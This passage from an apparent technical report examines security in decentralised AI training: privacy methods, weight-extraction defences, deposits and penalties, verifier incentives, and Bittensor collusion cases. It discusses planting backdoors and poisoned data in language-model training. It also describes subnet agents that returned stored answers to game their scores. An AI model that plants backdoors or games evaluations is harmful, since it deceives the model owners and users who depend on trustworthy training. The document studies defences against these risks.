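Using public data takes no extra computation, but it doesn't help an owner whose private records are the reason for training the model. Removing details such as names and addresses from those records takes little computation. However, a rare diagnosis combined with a small home town may still identify a patient, and deleting those too makes the data less useful.

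### Differential privacy

Differential privacy uses random noise to limit what a result can reveal about one person. Take two datasets, D and D′, that differ only in that person's data. A training method M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for every set S of possible results

P[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) in S] + δ

With ε = 0.1, one person's data can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ. The limit rises to about 2.7 times with ε = 1 and about 22,000 times with ε = 10. To train this way, a developer shrinks any gradient longer than a set maximum, to limit each person's influence, and then adds noise in proportion to that maximum.

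A trusted server can add the noise just once, to the average of the participants' updates, but it sees every update. Participants who don't trust the server can each add noise to their own update before sending it, but much more noise then ends up in the model. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, compared the two approaches with 100 workers and a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Accuracy was 83% with a trusted server and only about 30% when workers added their own noise. Ordinary training reaches about 99% on this task, though usually with far more than the 30 steps used in this comparison.

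Even these results had a weak privacy guarantee. In the digit experiments, ε was 26 to 28, and e^26 is about 200 billion, so the definition rules out very little. However, the guarantee covered a worker's whole dataset, which is harder to protect than a single record.

Developers can also train larger models with differential privacy. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with 1 billion parameters that Google trained this way from the start. It was the largest such model with published weights at the time. According to the report, adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning leaves the original training data unprotected.

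None of this helps an owner who sends private records to a hired worker, because that worker reads the records before anyone adds noise.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets a coordinator learn the sum of the participants' updates without seeing any individual update. Suppose A, B and C want to report changes of 3, 5 and 4 to one weight. Each pair first agrees on a secret random number, or mask: 20 for A and B, −7 for A and C, and 9 for B and C. One member of each pair adds the mask and the other subtracts it.

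- A sends 3 + 20 − 7 = 16.
- B sends 5 − 20 + 9 = −6.
- C sends 4 + 7 − 9 = 2.

The coordinator adds 16, −6 and 2 and gets 12, the correct total. Real systems draw the masks from a large range of whole numbers that wraps around, so a masked value on its own reveals nothing.

If B and C both give their masks to the coordinator, it can subtract them from A's message and recover the 3. In an open network, one person might be running both B and C. If C leaves before sending its message, two masks no longer cancel, and the coordinator gets 10 instead of 8. Practical protocols therefore let the remaining participants reconstruct the missing masks.

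The masks take little computation, since each pair of workers can agree on a short random seed once and generate all later masks from it. But they interfere with compression. In Covenant-72B, each worker chose a few values to send, and the rest were treated as zeros. Masking every value would turn those zeros into random numbers, and most of the compression would be lost.

The sum of the updates can also leak training data. If three hospitals each compute a gradient from 16 texts, the average of the three is the same as a gradient from 48 texts, and Li and Li recovered text from gradients that combined more texts than that. In *SoK*, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues contrast the masks, which cancel in the sum, with the noise in differential privacy, which does not cancel and so generally makes the model less accurate. A group that wants to protect both the individual updates and their sum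 needs both masks and noise.

### Computing on data the worker cannot read

Secure multiparty computation extends the idea from sums to whole programs. The owner splits each number into random shares and sends them to different workers, so 12 might become 45 for one worker and −33 for another. Neither share reveals anything alone. To add two hidden numbers, each worker adds its own shares, but to multiply them the workers have to exchange messages. Training consists mostly of multiplications, so the workers need fast connections, which volunteers rarely have. The workers can read everything if they pool their shares, so the owner has to find workers who will not collude.

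Homomorphic encryption requires only one worker. The owner sends encrypted data, the worker computes on it without decrypting it, and only the owner can decrypt the result. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) explains that fully homomorphic schemes support both addition and multiplication. Given encrypted versions of 3 and 4, a worker can produce an encrypted 7 or an encrypted 12 without learning any of these numbers.

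Functions such as exponentials need more than addition and multiplication, so developers replace them with polynomial approximations when training under fully homomorphic encryption. *Revisiting ML Training under Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that training still converges with such approximations. The paper also added differential privacy, because encryption does not stop the finished model from revealing its training data to its users.

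Encrypted training is extremely slow. *The Art of Mixology* (2026) cites an experiment that fine-tuned a two-layer language model on CoLA, a set of about 8,500 short sentences. One pass through the data took 67.1 hours on eight RTX 4090 gaming GPUs, or about 28 seconds per sentence. Unencrypted training of a model that small takes roughly 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations per pass, which one of those GPUs can do in a few seconds. Encryption therefore multiplied the GPU time by something like several hundred thousand. For Qwen3-1.7B, still a small language model, the paper estimates about 47 minutes per training example.

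*FELID* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) reported an eightfold speedup over the best earlier system. Fine-tuning a two-layer model with batches of 16 texts took 650 seconds, or about 41 seconds per text if the figure covers a single training step. An eightfold gain would still leave encrypted training tens of thousands of times slower than ordinary training, whereas secure hardware added 11 to 13% overhead in the tests on eight B200s.

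Encryption also does not stop a worker from skipping steps or returning an encrypted result from some other calculation, so the owner still has to check the work.

### Hidden updates can hide poison

Secrecy also makes workers' updates harder to check. If C in the three-party example adds 1,000 to its update, the coordinator gets a total of 1,012 and cannot tell who was responsible. Gauntlet's loss test, Krum and the median all require each update separately. Participants could in principle apply such rules to encrypted updates, but Allouah and colleagues point out that cryptographic methods handle averages efficiently and become inefficient for medians and nearest-neighbour searches.

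A participant could instead attach a zero-knowledge proof that its hidden update stays within a size limit. This would stop C from adding 1,000, but not from planting a backdoor with an update of normal size. Proving that the participant trained correctly still takes too much computation for most modern models.

In 2025, Allouah and colleagues proposed a compromise called CafCor. It uses noise that cancels, like the masks in secure aggregation, but is small enough for the coordinator to spot some outliers.

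1. Before training, each pair of workers agrees on a secret random seed.
2. At each step, a worker shrinks its gradient to the allowed length and adds noise generated from each seed, while its partner subtracts the same noise. The worker can also add some independent noise that does not cancel. It then sends a running average of its noisy gradients.
3. The coordinator looks for outliers much as RandEigen does, but gradually reduces their weight instead of discarding them. It uses the weighted average with the smallest spread.

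Malicious workers can tell the coordinator which seeds they share with honest workers, but they don't know the seeds that honest workers share with each other. The noise generated from those seeds still protects the honest workers' updates.

With five malicious workers out of 100, CafCor reached 83% accuracy on handwritten digits and 72% on pictures of clothing, the same as training with a trusted server and no attackers. When the malicious workers also gave their seeds to the coordinator, accuracy on the digits fell by 8 percentage points. Ignoring constants, the theoretical error caused by privacy noise is f + 1 times as large as with a trusted server, where f is the number of malicious workers. With five malicious workers out of 100, that is 6 times, compared with 100 times if every worker adds independent noise.

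The method may not work for a large language model. The experiments used a network with 431,080 parameters and the same weak privacy guarantees. The theoretical error grows in proportion to the number of parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter model has nearly 19,000 times as many as that network. The noise also makes honest updates look less alike, so a careful attacker's updates are harder to distinguish from them.

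### Pipeline stages that do not fit together later

Splitting a model into pipeline stages keeps the full weights from any single worker, but an attacker can leave and rejoin under new names until it has collected every stage. Suppose a model has 32 stages with 10 copies of each, and the coordinator assigns machines at random at every step. An attacker who controls one in every 10,000 machines would almost certainly have all 32 stages after 10,000 steps.

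Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) designed a defence against this in *Unextractable Protocol Models*. They work at Pluralis, which wants to sell access to jointly trained models and share the income with contributors. That business would fail if a contributor could take a copy of the model.

The defence repeatedly changes neighbouring stages together so that their combined effect stays the same. Suppose one stage multiplies its output by 3 and the next multiplies its input by 4, for a combined factor of 12. The protocol picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the 3 by it and divides the 4 by it, leaving 6 and 2, which still make 12. Next time it picks 5, and the stages hold 30 and 0.4. A thief who copied the first stage at the start and the second stage at the end has 3 and 0.4, which make 1.2 instead of 12.

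In a real model, a random invertible matrix T, often with millions of entries, takes the place of the random number. One stage multiplies its outgoing weights by T, the next multiplies its incoming weights by the inverse of T, and both are supposed to delete T afterwards. A thief needs the product of all the matrices used in between to join pieces taken at different times. Long and colleagues recommend orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the numbers without stretching them, so that rounding errors build up slowly.

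The protocol adds little overhead. In training, changing the weights every 100 steps added 1.6% to the running time and less than 1% to memory use. Versions of GPT-2 trained this way ended with practically the same loss as normally trained ones. For a finished model, changing the weights every 30 seconds made answers about 3% slower and took 10% more GPU memory. These results come from simulations on single machines. The training experiments used the Muon optimizer because the more common Adam stores squared gradients, which the protocol cannot convert when it changes the weights.

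A thief with mismatched pieces can try to repair them by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with mismatches between all its layers. At first it predicted text about as badly as a model with random weights. Bringing it to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train a model from scratch, and a stricter target of 17 took about 80%. Most individuals couldn't afford that much training for a large model, but a company that could afford to train its own might still want to save up to 40% of the tokens.

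### How many machines an attacker needs

The protection fails if an attacker gets matching pieces. A worker learns the matrices used while it is taking part, so it can convert its stage to the previous or next time step. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, Long and colleagues calculate that an attacker therefore has to obtain every stage within three consecutive steps. They give the chance of this happening at some point during T steps as

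1 − (1 − q^S)^(T − 2), where q = 1 − (1 − p)^(3R)

S is the number of stages, R is the number of copies of each stage, p is the attacker's share of all machines, and q is the chance of obtaining one particular stage within three steps. The table uses 32 stages, 10 copies of each and a million steps, which is almost a year at one change every 30 seconds.

| Attacker's share of machines | Chance of getting one particular stage within three steps | Chance of getting the whole model in a million steps |
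|---|---|---|
| 1% | 26% | About 2 in 10 trillion |
| 2% | 45% | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 3.4% | 65% | Slightly better than even |
| 5% | 79% | Almost certain, probably within a day |
| 10% | 96% | Almost certain, probably within minutes |

Long and colleagues assume that attackers control between 0.001% and 1% of the machines. Attackers can't raise this share by registering extra accounts, because each participant has to prove that it has a GPU. But recent runs have been so small that the assumption is doubtful. About 60 outside machines took part in Pluralis-8B at any one time, so a single machine made up more than 1% of the total.

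The formula overstates the risk in one respect, because it assumes every machine is reassigned at every step. The proposed rules keep machines in their stages and make newcomers wait two steps. If machines never moved, the attacker would need a machine in each of the 32 stages at once. Under random assignment, an attacker with 10% of the machines has about a one in a million chance of covering all 32 stages, but one with 30% has a 40% chance, so an honest majority is not enough to keep the weights secret.

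The formula also leaves out an attacker who stays for a long time and saves every matrix instead of deleting it. This attacker could convert its stage to any moment when it was present, and convert each end of the stage separately, so it would no longer need all the stages at once. Two machines in neighbouring stages at overlapping times would provide one matching join, and the attacker could then move to other stages and collect the remaining joins one by one. This would be slow because the rules don't let the attacker choose its next stage, but a long training run gives it plenty of time.

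An attacker can also calculate the missing matrix by comparing activations if the same input passes through the model at both times. This is unlikely in training, where the owner chooses the data, unless the attacker feeds in identical false activations from an earlier stage. Long and colleagues would catch that by comparing activations with earlier ones, as SENTINEL does. But each change of weights also changes the activations, so the verifiers would need the secret matrices to update their running averages. A dishonest verifier could save those matrices and help a thief join stolen stages. Once the model is in service, a customer can send the same text twice, so a customer who also runs some of the machines could find the missing matrix much more easily.

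## Deposits, payments and penalties

An owner who reruns one job in twenty will miss most cheats. If the workers only want money, the owner can still deter cheating by taking a deposit from each worker before they start and confiscating it after a proven fault.

### When cheating does not pay

Let s be what a worker saves by cheating on a job, p the chance that somebody checks the job, q the chance that a check detects the cheat, r the reward and D the deposit. An honest worker with computing costs c earns r − c. A cheat spends only c − s, but loses both the reward and the deposit with probability pq. On average the cheat earns

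r − c + s − pq(r + D)

Honesty therefore pays better when

pq(r + D) > s

Suppose cheating saves 100 and the job pays 120. The owner checks 10% of jobs with a test that detects cheating half the time, so pq is 5%. Then r + D must exceed 2,000, so the deposit must exceed 1,880, almost 16 times the pay for the job. If pq were 20%, a deposit of just over 380 would be enough. If pq were above about 83%, the threat of losing the reward would be enough without a deposit.

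A saboteur may gain much more from outside the run. If a competitor offers one million for a backdoor, the deposit has to be about 20 million, which nobody would put up for a job that pays 120. The chance that the check detects a backdoor, q, may also be close to zero, and then no realistic deposit is large enough.

Honest workers can lose their deposits too. If a check fails honest work with probability f, an honest worker loses pf(r + D) per job on average, and the condition becomes p(q − f)(r + D) > s. If f is 1%, the deposit in the example rises to about 1,921, and false alarms cost an honest worker about 2 per job. If f is 10%, the deposit rises to 2,380 and false alarms cost 25 per job. That is more than the profit of 20 that an honest worker with costs of 100 makes, so honest workers would leave unless the owner paid more.

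Checking more often allows a smaller deposit, but honest workers then face more checks, so their average loss stays the same. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for a market in which strangers run AI models for customers. If honest workers will accept losing 1% of their income and checks detect 90% of cheats, the false-alarm rate must be no higher than 0.9%. Bitwise reproducibility therefore helps with penalties as well as checking, because an honest worker's result then matches the checker's exactly. An owner could hardly confiscate deposits on SENTINEL's evidence, since about one in six of the workers it banned in one test was honest.

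### Cheating more than once

The inequality covers a single job, but a worker may do thousands under one deposit. In *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference*, Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) studied services that run models for customers and take only part of the deposit for each detected cheat. Suppose cheating saves $1 per query, the service checks 1% of queries, and the penalty is 20% of the deposit. With a deposit of $500, the expected penalty is $1, the same as the saving. After one detected cheat, the deposit is $400 and the expected penalty is 80 cents, so cheating is profitable from then on, and each further penalty makes it more profitable.

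With those settings, a provider who has a 5% chance of leaving each day would need to deposit at least 4% more. The longer a provider expects to stay, the larger this extra amount becomes, with no upper limit. From the settings and prices of three existing services, Shang and colleagues estimate that providers could earn 1.5 to 8% more by cheating, though they did not find anyone doing it. Their remedy is to base penalties and checks on each provider's record and to release deposits gradually. In simulations, this cut the profit from cheating by 31 to 54%. Confiscating the whole deposit after the first offence would eliminate the profit from cheating, but a provider wrongly accused would also lose its whole deposit.

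A worker can also take many jobs at once. With 100 jobs and a single deposit of 1,900, cheating on every job saves the worker 10,000, and the owner will probably detect about five of the cheats. If the owner keeps the deposit and refuses to pay for those five jobs, the worker loses only about 2,500. If the owner keeps the deposit and refuses to pay for any of the 100 jobs, the worker's expected loss is about 13,800, which is more than cheating saves.

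### Holding back pay instead of taking a deposit

A student with one gaming card may not be able to afford a deposit equal to the pay for 16 jobs. Lin and Zhang would let workers build up a deposit from their earnings. The network would hold each payment for seven days and, if it caught a worker cheating, confiscate all the payments it was holding for that worker.

A worker who does 200 jobs a day soon has 1,400 payments at stake. If cheating gains at most the price of one job and checks detect 90% of cheats, rerunning one job in 1,260 is enough to deter cheating. A worker who does ten times as many jobs has ten times as much to lose, so the network can check a tenth as often. Each worker therefore needs about 0.16 reruns a day, however busy they are. Lin and Zhang double this rate for safety. Newcomers have nothing at stake, so the network always checks their first job and asks for a deposit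 of about 11% of one payment. It reruns about 16 jobs before a worker who does 200 a day has built up the full 1,400 payments.

The proof assumes that workers cannot predict the checks and that checkers do not collude with them. BeeNet, a small live network, reruns some jobs and holds back pay for seven days, so workers also have to trust the network to pay them. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests, and all succeeded, but this does not show how well it catches cheats.

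The method suits separate jobs better than training. In a run with Covenant-72B's timing, a false update discovered after a week would have affected more than 450 later rounds. The owner could withhold the worker's pay but would have to return to an earlier copy of the model.

Workers with steady jobs also have future income to lose, which Kim and Park (2026) count as part of the deterrent in *MAGNET*. If honest work brings a profit of 20 per job and the worker has a 1% chance of leaving before each new one, the future profits are worth about 1,980. In the first example, 5% of the sum of 120 and 1,980 is 105, which exceeds the saving of 100 without any deposit. Kim and Park's formula leaves out the chance of detection, which makes the deterrent look stronger than it is. The threat fails if a banned worker can return under another name.

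### Why checkers may stop checking

In an open network, the checkers also work for money. Suppose a check costs 10 and a checker who finds a false result earns 500. Checking pays only if more than 2% of results are false. If deposits reduce cheating to 1%, a checker spends 1,000 on 100 checks and earns 500, so approving everything without checking is more profitable. Once workers realise this, they can cheat safely again, a problem researchers call the verifier's dilemma.

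According to *opML* (2024), which describes a system for checking AI computations on a blockchain, cheating settles at a rate of C / (R + L). C is the cost of a check, R is the checker's reward for catching a cheat, and L is the checker's loss if a cheat goes undetected. If C is 10 and R + L is 500, workers cheat 2% of the time, which would produce 2,000 false steps in a training run of 100,000. Raising the reward lowers the rate but never brings it to zero.

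Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security*, proved that if checking costs anything and checkers report only "success" or "fail", no payment rule makes it best for workers and checkers to be honest all the time. Their solution is to plant something for checkers to find:

1. The worker splits the run into stages and secretly marks some of them, 20% in the experiments, as flags. It trains each flagged stage with one of two alternative random seeds. This only changes the order of the data, so it does not harm the model.
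2. The worker publishes hashes of the weights after every stage and a commitment to the list of flags.
3. Checkers rerun random stages with the normal seed. If the result does not match, they try an alternative seed and report which type of flag they found.
4. The network pays for each correctly identified flag and penalises wrong answers. A lazy checker who guesses the type will be wrong half the time.

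If rerunning a stage costs 10, an honest checker spends about 12 per stage, including the second attempts. The guarantee requires a payment of more than 110 per flag, or 22 per stage on average.

Zhao and colleagues' formulas also show how a deposit can reduce the checking needed. Take a run of 1,000 stages that pays twice its computing cost, with no rival workers racing to finish it. Each checker has to rerun 31 stages if there is no deposit, but only two if the deposit equals the reward. Two are enough because a worker who cheats risks the pay for the whole run to save the cost of a few stages. A saboteur who alters one stage would be caught only 1.6% of the time with 31 reruns and 0.1% with two.

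The scheme also needs most checkers to be honest. If one of five checkers colludes with the worker, the checkers have to rerun 60% more stages, and if two collude, they have to rerun four times as many. Zhao and colleagues tested the scheme on two small image-recognition tasks, with no real deposits.

Peer prediction pays checkers based on how their reports compare, and *It Takes Two* (2024) applies it to this dilemma. Opentensor's *Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024) describes a version that pays two checkers if their reports on the same job match and subtracts a payment if their reports on different jobs also match. Two checkers who approve everything earn nothing, because their reports always match. But if only 1% of results are false, two honest checkers' reports on different jobs also match 98% of the time, so they earn almost nothing unless the payments are very large. *VeriLLM* (2025)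 has checkers report results that are hard to guess without doing the computation. Its proof assumes that each checker is honest or dishonest independently of the others, which would be false if one person ran several of them.

### Copying and collusion on Bittensor

Bittensor has some of the best-documented cases because people can sell its tokens and the network publishes its records. It consists of separate markets called subnets, in which validators score the workers. A validator earns more if its scores are close to the median, which gives more weight to validators with a larger stake (the tokens they have put at risk).

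A validator can match the median without checking anything. Opentensor, the organisation behind Bittensor, observed some validators copying other people's scores and earning at least as much as those who did the work. According to Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers calculated the likely median and submitted that. They earned more per token than any honest validator, because honest validators disagree slightly.

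Bittensor's remedy is to encrypt new scores and publish them later, so that copiers have only old ones. Opentensor simulated this with records from 30 subnets and a copier who held 5% of the stake. In 20 subnets, a delay of between 1.2 and 22.8 hours reduced the copier's earnings below those of the median validator. In the other ten, no delay it tried was long enough. In all 30, the copier still earned more by copying than by handing the tokens to another validator. Learn Bittensor says that no delay will work if the workers' ranking hardly changes. That could easily happen in training, where a worker with many fast GPUs is likely to rank high every day.

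According to Learn Bittensor's *τemplar*, some workers on the subnet that used Gauntlet to train a 1.2-billion-parameter model also uploaded copies of other people's updates. Others earned a good rating and then switched off their machines. One Christmas Day, somebody disrupted the whole subnet by sending updates with very large values, and the developers spent 48 hours fixing the problem.

Schilbe's *How We Stop Miners From Abusing Our Incentive Mechanism* describes a subnet that rewards the best AI shopping agent. Within weeks, the leading agents had stopped shopping and instead returned stored answers, which scored over 90%. Some participants later disguised the answers with a simple cipher. Until somebody noticed the trick, q was zero for it, so a deposit would not have deterred it.

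A worker can also bribe a checker. If a caught worker loses 2,000 and the checker's bounty is 500, any bribe between those amounts leaves both better off. Giving the checker the whole 2,000 removes the incentive for a bribe, but a worker who secretly controls the checker's account can then report itself and get the money back.

Bittensor's scoring depends on honest validators holding more than half the stake. *BitTensor* (2020), the paper that proposed the network, assumes they do and argues that a dishonest group's share would then shrink. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, studied records from all 64 subnets up to February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake, and in more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets held a majority. Workers' pay also depended more on their stake than on their scores.

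Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, measured how few wallets would have to collude, but not whether any did. Their data ended the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets. They suggest limiting the stake that counts for each wallet, but a rich holder could avoid the limit by using several wallets.

### What a new identity costs

In April 2024, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect to io.net, a network that rents out other people's GPUs, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Their operators hoped for free tokens, and Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that some sellers offered virtual GPUs for the purpose. In *Token and Reward Related News*, io.net says it caught the fakes by sending them heavy jobs that they had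 no hardware to complete. A test like this makes each account cost as much as using a real GPU, but only if the network tests all the accounts at the same time. Otherwise one GPU could take the test for several accounts in turn.

Networks can also make extra identities unprofitable. In Kim and Park's design, a worker who splits the same hardware among ten accounts needs ten deposits and earns no more in total. In Gauntlet's first run, Lidin and colleagues subtracted the lowest score from each worker's score and made pay proportional to the square of the difference. If that difference were proportional to the number of GPUs, ten GPUs would earn ten times as much in one account as they would split among ten. But this also puts a volunteer with a single GPU at a disadvantage.

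These rules do little to stop an attacker who wants influence instead of pay. An attacker with 60 fake workers has to deposit 1,880 for each, or 112,800 in total, but gets the money back if nobody proves a fault. A fee that the network keeps would cost the attacker more, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too.

Few of these mechanisms have had a real test:

| Mechanism | Proved under assumptions | Simulated or tested | Used for real payments |
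|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back earnings (Lin and Zhang) | Yes, for profit-seeking workers | Worked examples only | BeeNet uses a version and pays in credits |
| Penalties that depend on past conduct (Shang and colleagues) | Yes, against workers who cheat at a constant rate | Simulations | No |
| Planted flags (Zhao and colleagues) | Yes, if most checkers are honest | Two small image tasks | No |
| Deposit plus lost future income (Kim and Park) | Only a simplified argument | Software tests | No |
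| Delayed scores (Opentensor) | For a single round | Simulation with real records | Available on Bittensor |
| Squared pay and assigned data (Lidin and colleagues) | No | Simulations of the ranking only | Yes, in a 1.2-billion-parameter run |

### Volunteers who work for nothing

Few people would pay a deposit to donate computing time. Laziness is also less of a problem with unpaid volunteers, because anyone who wants to save electricity can stop volunteering.

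BOINC projects reward volunteers with credit, a score with no cash value. A day's work on a standard reference computer earns 200 points. Volunteers get credit only after the project has validated their result. Those whose results match usually receive the same amount, however much credit they claimed, so exaggerating gains nothing. But credit gives people a reason to cheat, as SETI@home found with its ranking of volunteers. The cryptocurrency Gridcoin pays people according to their BOINC credit.

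Reputation can replace a deposit. BOINC's adaptive replication in effect puts each new computer on probation until it has a good record. If probation lasts 20 jobs and each costs the volunteer 100 in computing, replacing a banned identity costs 2,000. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty is 100 per false result, the same as in the first example. The volunteer needs no money up front, and the project can use the results from probation, but the project has to run every newcomer's jobs twice.

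Probation is also harder on a saboteur than a deposit of the same value, because the saboteur never gets the work back. But someone who stands to gain one million would still profit after 9,000 jobs of honest work, and few genuine volunteers would accept a probation that long.

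## Who must still be trusted

Checks, deposits and probation limit what dishonest workers can do, but they do much less to limit the people who run these safeguards. The owner still has to trust the people who hold the deposits, choose which work to check and write the software that everyone installs.

### The coordinator

INTELLECT-2 had two central coordinating services, a discovery service and an orchestrator. When a contributor's machine joined, it sent its internet address and hardware details to the discovery service. The orchestrator read the list of these machines, invited machines into the run and gave them tasks. Jaghouar and colleagues kept the addresses in one place partly so that contributors could not find each other's machines and flood them with traffic. They plan to replace the central services with a table spread across the participants' machines. That table would have no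 single operator, but someone with enough fake machines might control part of it.

A dishonest coordinator could turn honest workers away or halt the run. It could also defeat other protections without doing any training itself. Duplicating a job catches false results only if the two copies go to unrelated workers, and the coordinator picks the workers. If it sends both copies to accomplices, they can return matching false results. Refereed delegation also fails if every worker is an accomplice. In a pipeline, a coordinator could move one accomplice from stage to stage until the accomplice had copied the whole model.

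The owner can take away some of this power by using a public formula to assign workers, though the coordinator would still decide who was on the list of workers. INTELLECT-2 already used such a formula to choose problems. To assign workers this way, the owner would need a random number that nobody knows until the list is final. Otherwise an attacker could keep registering addresses until some of them got the assignments the attacker wanted.

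INTELLECT-2 also relied on relay servers to pass new weights to the workers. The training machines published the hash of each file through the same relays. Unless the training machines also signed the hash, a dishonest relay could replace both the file and the hash. An honest worker would then generate text with the wrong weights, fail validation and lose its deposit. Workers could guard against this by comparing the hashes from several relays.

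### Validators and storage

In the Covenant-72B run, the validator chose which updates went into the model, so it could have favoured accounts it secretly controlled. With 20 accounts, it could have filled every place in a round. Scaling updates relative to the median size would not have helped, because the validator's own updates would have set the median.

Other participants can look for this kind of favouritism because they can read the stored updates. A second validator could score the same updates and compare its ranking with the first one's. But the scores depend on random samples of text and on each worker's past ratings. Two honest validators will therefore disagree a little, which would make slight favouritism hard to tell from chance.

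A validator can also reject good files and so make honest workers lose their deposits. If validators had to publish the evidence for each rejection, anyone with the same weights could repeat the check and expose a false rejection.

The storage provider has less power. If participants publish hashes of their files, the provider cannot change a file without being noticed. It can still read anything they have not encrypted, delete files, close accounts or slow uploads. Gauntlet accepts updates only during a short window, so a delay of a few minutes could keep an honest worker out of a round. Cloudflare stored the updates for Covenant-72B and protected INTELLECT-2's central services, so it could have interrupted both runs.

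### Software and data

While preparing INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues found that training collapsed in its later stages whenever they used torch.compile, a PyTorch feature meant to speed up programs. This happened at every model size they tried. They suspected a single faulty routine and turned the feature off.

No worker had cheated, and re-execution would not have revealed the fault, because a checker using the same software would have run the same faulty routine and got the same result. Bitwise reproducibility requires everyone to reproduce such mistakes exactly. The collapse was obvious in this case, but a subtler fault could have gone unnoticed.

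A malicious programmer could alter the training software so that every honest worker running it helps plant a backdoor. The owner can publish the source code for others to inspect and use a hash to identify the approved version, but the hash shows only that everyone is running the same program. Comparing the results with those of a second, independently written program can expose errors that the two don't share, though the owner would have to allow for rounding differences.

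Checks on training data have a similar limit. Suppose an owner publishes a Merkle root for ten million documents, and a supplier has slipped 100 poisoned ones among them. The workers train on exactly the specified documents and pass every check, but the model still learns from the poisoned ones. Somebody has to find those by reading or filtering the text before the owner publishes the root.

A supplier of a small part of the data can have a large influence. The final phase of Covenant-72B's training, which raised its MMLU score, used about 1.3% of the training text. About a quarter of the text in that phase was the same kind of web text used earlier, and the rest was instructions, code, mathematics and synthetic web text. Synthetic text is typically written by language models, so the owner also depends on the developers of those models.

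INTELLECT-2 depended on whoever had trained QwQ-32B, its starting model. The checks did not cover the starting weights, so they would have missed a backdoor already in them. The training problems came from existing collections, and any wrong answers there would have rewarded wrong solutions. Prime Intellect then used another developer's model to remove problems that were too easy or too hard. In an earlier test with a smaller model, rewards barely improved until the researchers did this kind of filtering, so a poor choice of data can spoil a run even if every worker is honest.

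### Covenant AI's break with Bittensor

If a blockchain pays the workers, the owner also depends on the people who can change the blockchain's rules. Covenant AI, the developer of Covenant-72B, announced on 9 April 2026 that it was leaving the Bittensor network. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reported that Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of keeping authority over a network that was supposed to have no central control.

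Bittensor presented itself as having a "triumvirate", three people who managed updates to the network through a multisig, an account that acts only when enough keyholders sign. This description comes from Crowdfund Insider's *Covenant AI Announces Exit from Bittensor Project After Calling it Decentralization “Theatre”* (2026). Dare said that in practice Steeves kept control and made changes alone. The German news site BTC-ECHO lists Covenant AI's more specific accusations:

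- Steeves suspended emissions to its subnets. Emissions are the newly issued tokens that fund a subnet.
- Steeves took away its moderation rights.
- Steeves downgraded its infrastructure without its agreement.
- Steeves put financial pressure on it with visible token sales during the conflict.

The first accusation is the most serious for anyone planning a training run. According to Unchained's *Covenant AI calls Bittensor decentralization theatre exits network as TAO falls 15*, Dare's statement meant that the team had lost its income.

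Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*. Particle News' *Covenant AI quits Bittensor over centralization claims as TAO falls* cites a CoinCentral report that Dare had also sold about 37,000 tokens.

Public statements show that Covenant AI left and gave these reasons, but BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of the accusations at the time. The ledger could settle some of them because it records transfers and rule changes. Anyone can check whether payments to a subnet fell and which account made a change, but not who controls that account. If a change requires two of three keys and one person holds two, the ledger shows two valid signatures, just as it would if two people had agreed.

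The ledger does not record why somebody sold tokens either. If a subnet's income depends on the market price of its token, a large holder can reduce that income just by selling. Such a sale could have reduced payments to Covenant AI even if Steeves was right that he could not suspend them.

After the split, people close to Steeves announced plans to tie subnet ownership to locked tokens, which owners could not sell quickly. BTC-ECHO took this to mean that the existing rules on ownership and control may have been inadequate. Bittensor survived Covenant AI's departure. More than 70 subnet teams attended its conference in Montreal in September, according to BrandingBuzz.Agency's press release *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026).

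Covenant AI had already finished its model and published the weights, so it did not lose the model in the dispute. If payments had stopped in the middle of the run, many workers would probably have left. Covenant AI could have restarted from saved weights, but only after finding another way to pay workers and record their scores.

Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* explains that Gensyn divides responsibility between two organisations. A foundation in the Cayman Islands looks after the network's resources and helps with governance "as the network decentralizes", while a separate company develops the technology as a service provider. An owner with a complaint knows whom to approach but still has to trust both organisations.

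### Known identities and contracts

Some owners admit only people they can identify, as in INTELLECT-1 and Psyche Consilience, Nous Research's run to train a 40-billion-parameter model. INTELLECT-1 used at most 14 machines at a time, with 112 H100 GPUs in total. At one point, contributors could take part only by renting H100s that Prime Intellect had selected, at around $20 an hour, according to Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?*. These contributors paid for the computing but had no physical access to the machines, so Prime Intellect depended more on the data centres it had chosen than on the contributors.

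A whitelist prevents Sybil attacks and stops banned participants from returning under new names. It also gives participants a reputation to lose, which works like a deposit and can easily be worth more than one. But knowing who the participants are does not make a false result easier to detect. If no check can find a backdoor, the owner will never learn which participant to blame. An attacker may also break into an approved participant's machine.

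A contract with a cloud provider lets the owner sue if the provider breaks it. A large provider can usually afford to pay compensation, and it would lose other customers if they learned that it had copied a customer's data. However, standard cloud contracts usually cap compensation at roughly what the customer paid over some period. An owner who paid $100,000 over that period and lost weights worth $5 million would recover at most about 2% of the loss. The owner would also have to prove who copied the weights.

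| Arrangement | What it deters | What it does little about |
|---|---|---|
| Whitelist | Fake accounts, and cheating by participants with a reputation to protect | Hacked machines, and insiders who are offered more than their reputation is worth |
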